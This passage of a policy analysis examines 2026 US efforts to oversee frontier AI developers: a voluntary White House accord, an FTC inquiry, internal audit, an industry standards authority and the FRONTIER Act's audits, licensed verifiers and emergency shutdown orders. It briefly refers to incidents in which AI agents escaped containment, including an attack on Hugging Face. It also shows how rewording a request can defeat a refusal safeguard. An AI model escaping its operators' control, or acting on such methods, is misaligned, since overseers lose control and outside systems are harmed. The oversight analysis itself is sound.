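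By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin applies the same test to the accord. He writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The firmer "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

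It is hard to see how the accord could pass. Nobody can tell whether the audits will be effective until someone decides what the auditors must test. The companies are allowed to keep results secret, so outsiders cannot verify them. No agency monitors the companies, and a breach has no set penalty. The December dates let outsiders verify only whether a company has hired people and held meetings. The comparison is a little unfair to the White House, though. A company that comes before Martin's old committee wants the government to approve a deal, so the committee can withhold approval, but the accord's signatories were not asking for permission to do anything.

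The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, sees the looseness as mostly a strength. Companies can pick a capable auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and can change their methods as models change. Cato also thinks that a public commitment gives the government enough power to punish bad actors, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that breaks it.

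The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, but it would have to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. The signatories' belief that companies "should" have auditors is too vague to help much with that. The FTC would have a much better case if a company announced that it had hired an independent auditor and the auditor was a firm it partly owned. Even then, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can fine the company if it breaks that order, so a developer could probably mislead the public about its safety controls once without paying a federal fine.

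Independently of the accord, the FTC disclosed on 30 September that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for weeks, according to AI Central. The inquiry concerns how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about the incidents. The FTC plans to issue formal demands for information and to compel testimony from executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed several of the incidents. The inquiry may end without a case, but the FTC will see evidence beyond what the companies chose to publish.

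AI Central reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has called the laboratories' safety campaign a "moat" strategy, meaning that they want compliance costs to keep competitors out. He may be willing to pursue OpenAI for misleading people, but he has little reason to help turn the accord into an industry-wide standard.

Courts might give the accord some force in other ways. Cato suggests that judges could come to treat the four layers as normal practice, so that a developer without an auditor would look careless when an injured person sued. Shareholders of a Delaware company could probably also inspect an auditor's report to the board committee before suing. The report could prove that the directors knew of a danger, though that alone would not make them liable. But managers who expect an audit report to reach court may prefer an auditor who writes mild ones.

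### An internal team that managers do not control

OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed warnings from inside the company. An internal checking team that reports to the same executives could be ignored too, so the accord's second layer is useful only if the team can take its concerns to someone above them.

Large companies already have a profession for this, called internal audit. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether the company's own controls work and report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out how AI developers might use them. A chief audit executive proposes a plan saying which teams and systems to examine, and the board approves it. The auditors need access to four kinds of information:

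- documents that describe the company's structure, such as safety policies and organisation charts
- internal reports and descriptions of how each control should work
- interviews with staff, incident records and internal test results
- technical material, including model evaluations, logs and code

Access to technical material gives the best evidence, but each additional person with access makes theft or a leak more likely. Gomez and colleagues therefore lean towards a mixed arrangement, in which an employee leads the work and brings in outside specialists who see only what they need.

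They also distinguish between checking a model, the systems around it and the people who make decisions about it. Checking the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date fastest because users find new ways around its safeguards. Checks of access controls and monitoring last longer. A check of decision-making lasts longest and costs least. It covers who can approve a release, who can override a safety rule and how warnings reach senior managers, which is where OpenAI seems to have had trouble. The accord covers "controls, monitoring, and detection", which a company could read as excluding its own executives' conduct.

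Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major releases. At that rate, a yearly audit would cover about three releases at once and report on some of them long after the public began using them. A team could check decision-making once a year, but it would have to check models far more often.

To make the team independent of managers, the board committee should appoint its head, set that person's pay and have sole power to dismiss the head. The people who design the safety controls should not also check them. At OpenAI, for example, a checking team inside the safety department would be auditing its own boss's work.

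Even this is not enough at Meta or at xAI's parent, SpaceX, where the founder controls the board. An internal auditor there could take a warning to the committee, but its members would know that the founder could remove them. Gomez and colleagues note that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

If Congress turns the accord into law, it will have to define internal auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main American statute on companies' financial controls, does not, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *The IIA Calls for Modernizing SOX to Strengthen Investor Protection* (2026). The institute represents the profession and wants Congress to recognise it, but the lack of a definition would matter to anyone trying to enforce the accord's second layer, because a company could call two junior employees in its legal department its internal auditors.

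### The objection that incumbents are writing the rules

AI Central's main complaint is that the accord will become law in the form the six companies chose. Those companies would then comply from the first day, while smaller ones would have to build everything from scratch. It cites the accord's length, 308 words, to argue that the six gained this advantage with little effort.

Such costs weigh more on small companies. If the four layers cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.05% of sales from a company that sells $40 billion and 20% from one that sells $100 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California did with its revenue threshold. The harder problem is that the large companies may define what counts as a good test or a qualified auditor. A company that publishes its model's weights may be unable to pass a test that suits a model running on its developer's own computers,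 because anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he had no quarrel with guardrails, only with "who writes them". Consistent with this, Cohere later signed the Paris call, which includes independent testing. In August, Nolan (2026) had reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were complaining about the secrecy. Companies could submit new models for government review up to 30 days before release, but the White House had not published which models were eligible or how the review worked.

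Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, thinks many people at the large companies hold their views on safety "very genuinely". He adds in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the companies' commercial position is vulnerable because cheaper models are catching up. Mozilla estimated in September that open models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Strict rules on open models would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from this competition.

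Unlike a cartel, the incumbents were not united on regulation. Zuckerberg and Huang, who run two of the richest companies that signed, both opposed new rules. Meta and Nvidia had not been demanding binding oversight, although AI Central writes that all the signatories had. A rule can also be good even if its backers want to exclude competitors. The big companies' interest is a strong reason to have others write the tests, but only a weak reason to go without them.

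### Hassabis's proposal for a regulator like FINRA

On 14 July Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had proposed something much stronger than the accord. He wanted an American standards body similar to FINRA, the brokers' organisation that grew out of the Maloney Act. The industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it. Developers would submit new models up to 30 days before release, and independent technical experts would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to deploy a model in the United States.

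Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already helping to develop a similar plan for an independent agency that would report to the SEC. The government had been acting case by case. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes at officials' request before releasing one of its own models. Both companies called these measures excessive, so they had reason to want a regulator with published rules.

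Three former and current policy specialists, two of whom had been chief AI officer or adviser at federal agencies, examined the idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought that a body like FINRA could work, but they raised several difficulties:

- Companies that pay their own examiners may get lenient ones, as banks did from credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. FINRA's answer is a board on which public members outnumber industry members, and even there critics worry that the public members drift towards the industry's view.
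- Examiners would learn how to make models do dangerous things, which FINRA's never do. Foreign spies would want that information, and some of it might have to stay secret from the public that the body serves.
- Developers currently decide which outsiders may test a model, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. A regulator on those terms would see only what companies chose to show it.
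- Scientists have no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is, and a certificate may be out of date once the developer changes the model.

They recommend that no money from AI companies go into deciding what "safe" means, though the companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because an examiner paid by the industry does less damage when someone else has set the standard for passing.

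The federal plan had failed by the end of the summer. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it in a phone call. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the technology publication The Information, says that a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

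### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. They have tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The planned standards authority does not seem to have launched by early December. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, but the steps announced after the 3 December meeting, as CNA reported them, concern the accord and not the authority. The authority also has no known power to punish a company, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that its enforcement powers had not been set out.

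Much of the confusion comes from people using the phrase "a FINRA for AI" for different plans:

| | Hassabis's proposal | The Treasury's plan | The companies' authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Oversees the body | The SEC receives its reports | None planned |
| Testing | The body tests models before release | Unclear | Supports outside tests; the founders have not decided whether it will run its own |
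| Whether companies must take part | Not at first, later yes | Unclear | No; the founders have not settled the membership rules |
| State in early December 2026 | A proposal | Stalled | In preparation |

The authority's founders want it to set standards for testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors would fill the accord's most obvious gap, but the companies being audited would control the body that decides who may audit them. The founders also have to divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests some models. According to 李, Meta and most developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, although the authority might cover them later if their models became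 capable enough.

The list of possible leaders ran from Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, to Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The founders had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano are serious critics of the industry's safety record, so their presence would be a good sign. But METR evaluates the founders' models, and Christiano has a duty to the parent of one founder, OpenAI, so both would need to explain how they would handle those conflicts.

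Unlike FINRA, whose membership is compulsory for most brokers, the authority could not bar anyone from the industry. If a member skipped the agreed tests, the authority could say so publicly, withdraw a certificate or expel the member, but the member could still sell its model. These penalties would be stronger if large customers or insurers refused to deal with uncertified developers, but none is known to have promised that.

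Competitors who agree on when their products may go on sale can also break antitrust law. Common testing standards are usually lawful, but an agreement by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back a type of model would be much riskier. Congress exempted the 1933 recovery codes from antitrust law but has given the authority no such protection. The FTC, whose chairman suspects a barrier to competition, helps enforce that law.

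The White House could still give the authority some official standing. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, which is due to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and so supervised FINRA. Companies do not need permission to form a private association, so the word "permit" suggests government recognition.

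If the government made membership compulsory, an agency would probably need the power to overrule the authority, as the SEC can overrule FINRA. That would return the three companies to something close to Hassabis's original plan, which Zuckerberg and Huang have already helped to stop.

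## The FRONTIER Act and checks by licensed outside bodies

A bill in the House of Representatives would require outside audits of AI developers nationwide and let the Commerce Secretary stop a dangerous model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The White House accord of September lets companies choose whether to hire auditors.

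The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page draft that the two released in June. That draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the two split it up and put the rules for the most powerful models in a separate bill (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places heavier duties on larger companies. Each tier also owes everything the tiers below it owe.

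| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department and disclose major owners; report on the risks of internal use every three months |
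| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier, so a start-up that has spent billions but sold almost nothing stays in the lowest tier. But it would reach the middle tier once its revenue over three years reached $50 million, whereas California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue.

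A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train an equally dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, the Act would not cover its developer unless Congress amended it.

A large developer could not lawfully train or run a frontier model without registering, so registration looks a little like the federal licence that Senator Borah proposed in 1937. But the Under Secretary could not refuse a registration, and the penalty for operating without one would be only $10,000 a day.

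The Act's reporting duty is stricter than California's. A company must report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within three days of learning the facts. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft allowed 15 days.

### Checking compliance and checking the plan

Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have to report any significant departure from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Illinois will require a similar compliance audit from 2028.

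A very large developer would also need an independent verification organization, an outside body with a federal licence, to judge whether its framework is good enough. The verifier would examine the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards as well, and its review would cover models the company uses only internally.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to send each new model 1,000 requests for help making a biological weapon, and to release the model only if it refuses at least 95% of them. Staff run the test, the model refuses 960 requests, the right executive signs the result, and the company releases the model. The compliance auditor finds no violations.

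The verifier asks how much protection a 96% refusal rate gives against a persistent user. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, someone who rewords the request 20 times has about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. The verifier can report that the 95% rule is inadequate, even though the company followed it exactly.

The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This improves on the shareholders' point of view because it counts the harm to outsiders in full. But a model can meet the standard without a safeguard that would prevent far more damage than it costs. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model meets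 the standard, even if a safeguard costing $100 million would remove most of the risk.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

Accountants distinguish an audit, in which they test a company's records, from a review, in which they mostly question managers and look for odd figures. After a review they can say only that they noticed nothing wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a comparable scale for AI with four assurance levels. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

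These levels measure how far an outsider can rely on a finding, but a reliable finding can still answer an unhelpful question. In the example above, a compliance audit at the fourth level would leave almost no doubt that the model had refused 960 requests, but it wouldn't show whether 95% was a sensible rule. A quick check of the framework might catch the bad rule but miss that the staff had thrown away earlier, worse results. At the lower levels, auditors can properly conclude only that the systems they saw met the standard at the time, provided the company's records were honest. Price, Waterhouse's audits of McKesson & Robbins failed because the company's records were dishonest.

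The FRONTIER Act does not specify an assurance level. Its compliance audit would probably fall near the bottom of the scale, since it happens once a year and the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The verifier would rank higher because it works continuously, can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and must report any significant limits on what it saw. It would still depend heavily on the developer to show it the relevant material.

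A verifier with full access can inspect every record of a test and still be unsure what the model would do outside it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage founded and which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models behave as they do.

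### After a bad assessment

The verifier must report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so managers cannot soften the report first. The company then has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough.

But the bill does not require companies to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million a day from a company that ignored the report, but not from one that replied on time that it would change nothing. The Under Secretary could order another assessment or tighten the minimum requirements for every company's framework, which would take months.

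Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, similarly thinks outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools to back them up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

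If the FRONTIER Act were fully in force when the imaginary developer deleted its promise of outside testing on 10 June 2028 and released its model the next day, the compliance auditor could hardly object. If the verifier decided on 11 June that its earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to say so by 18 June. The company would have until 25 June to answer, the verifier until 2 July to judge the answer, and the company until 9 July to send both to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any point, but the model could stay on sale the whole time unless the danger was imminent.

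### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

If the danger is imminent, the decision leaves the company. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, and "imminent" means that the risk is present or impending. A verifier who sees such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can act without a verifier. The procedure has four steps:

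1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination, which needs no technical assessment. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
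3. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and it stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

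Anyone who breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the breach is wilful.

A president who disliked a company could misuse this power, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes that easy to imagine. The president can fire the Secretary at will, and the Secretary picks the officer who runs the hearing. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. If the suspended model brought in half of a company's $40 billion in yearly sales, a 45-day suspension would cost the company about $2.5 billion in sales. The threat of an order might be enough to make the company give in on an unrelated issue.

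The bill has some protections against this. Congress would have to receive a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's published procedure, which would replace the improvised requests and export controls of June 2026. But this limit would apply only when the official gives imminent catastrophe as a main reason, so the Pentagon could still label a developer a supply-chain risk.

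A Secretary could also misuse the power by not using it. If a verifier warned of an imminent disaster at a company the administration liked, nobody could compel the Secretary to act, though the warning would at least exist in writing.

### Choosing, paying and finding the verifiers

The developer chooses the verifier and presumably pays it, as companies do with their auditors under the accord. The bill's licensing rules are meant to limit this conflict of interest. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money comes from. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

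This rule gives verifiers a reason to report bad news. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, as lawyers do in a prospectus, so that the report protects them whatever goes wrong. But verifiers would also have a financial reason to withhold bad news, because only a handful of companies would be in the top tier, and a verifier that lost one of them might lose a quarter of its income. The bill does not prevent a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a friendlier one. The SEC recommended in 1940 that auditors who gave up an engagement should tell the stockholders why, and the Under Secretary could adopt a similar rule.

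Verifiers would face much less legal risk than accountants who certify false figures in a registration statement. The FRONTIER Act makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where an injured person proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes practical sense because no verifier could pay for a trillion-dollar accident, and few would enter the business if they were liable for one. A cap on damages would have solved this problem without excusing ordinary carelessness.

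Qualified people are also scarce. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His bill with Republican Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for 30 to 60 days before release. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

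To allow for the shortage of verifiers, the FRONTIER Act delays a very large developer's duty to hire one until a year after the first verifier with room for a client gets its licence. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December, the first licence might come in the spring of 2028, and the duty would begin in the spring of 2029. Any delay in the new office would postpone the duty further, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office's only basis is a single line in the bill's definitions.

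### Secrecy and cost

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full report on how to get past a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the published version, and the public cannot use freedom-of-information law to get the rest. The Under Secretary can review a redaction if a federal or participating state official complains that it is too broad, but journalists and researchers have no right to request a review. The public may also not hear about provisional orders, since the Secretary is only required to publish final ones.

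The cost of these checks would fall unevenly. A company that has just entered the top tier spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a verifier that charged $50 million would add about 1.5% to its spending. A company at the bottom of the middle tier spends about $330 million a year but may have only $17 million in revenue. A $5 million compliance audit would also add about 1.5% to its spending, but would take about 30% of its revenue. Such companies rely on investors' money, so the audit probably would not ruin them, though it would give them another reason to stay below the middle tier's threshold.

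### What would happen to the state laws

For three years, the June draft would have blocked state rules on how companies build AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, called three years "a lifetime in AI" at a debate described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

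The July bill is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets. States could still apply general laws and protect children, so California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance, could probably continue. The emergency shutdown power that Californian officials proposed in November might also survive, because it is not plainly about disclosure, audits or reporting.

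Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state definitions create uncertainty for companies that operate nationwide and burden small ones most. The complaint is reasonable for AI law in general but weaker here, because these three state laws mostly resemble one another and place their main duties on a few very rich companies.

On 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which the clause would become a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. It will not always be obvious which law is more protective. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, and a court could compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty. The new bill text might settle the point, but it had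 not appeared by the end of November.

### Who supports the bill, and its prospects

OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. OpenAI's support fits its complaint that it paused training without knowing what its rivals were doing, and a single federal law would also have spared it from following the three state laws. AI safety groups are more divided. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the June draft because it limited what states could do, as did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The Center for Democracy & Technology has warned of "regulatory moats" and pointed out that proposals aimed at catastrophes may miss harm to civil rights.

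Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the same day. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests and have the committee vote in September. Obernolte later hoped for a November hearing and a full House vote in December. The House does not seem to have voted as of early December, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

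The sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Trump might also veto the bill. His executive order of 2 June rejected compulsory licensing or approval of models, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act would give his Commerce Secretary the power to shut a model down. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every seat were filled and every member voted.

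Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a competing bill that would give a similar shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. As introduced, Lieu's bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it excludes structured tests and models that their developer has not offered to others. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is also drafting his own bill on testing and audits. He would reject any bill that stopped states from going further than Congress.

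Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act should satisfy him on that point. But in July her Republican partners presented the bill as a uniform national standard, and a federal floor would still let some states set stricter rules than others. A president who already dislikes regulating the industry would have one less reason to sign it.
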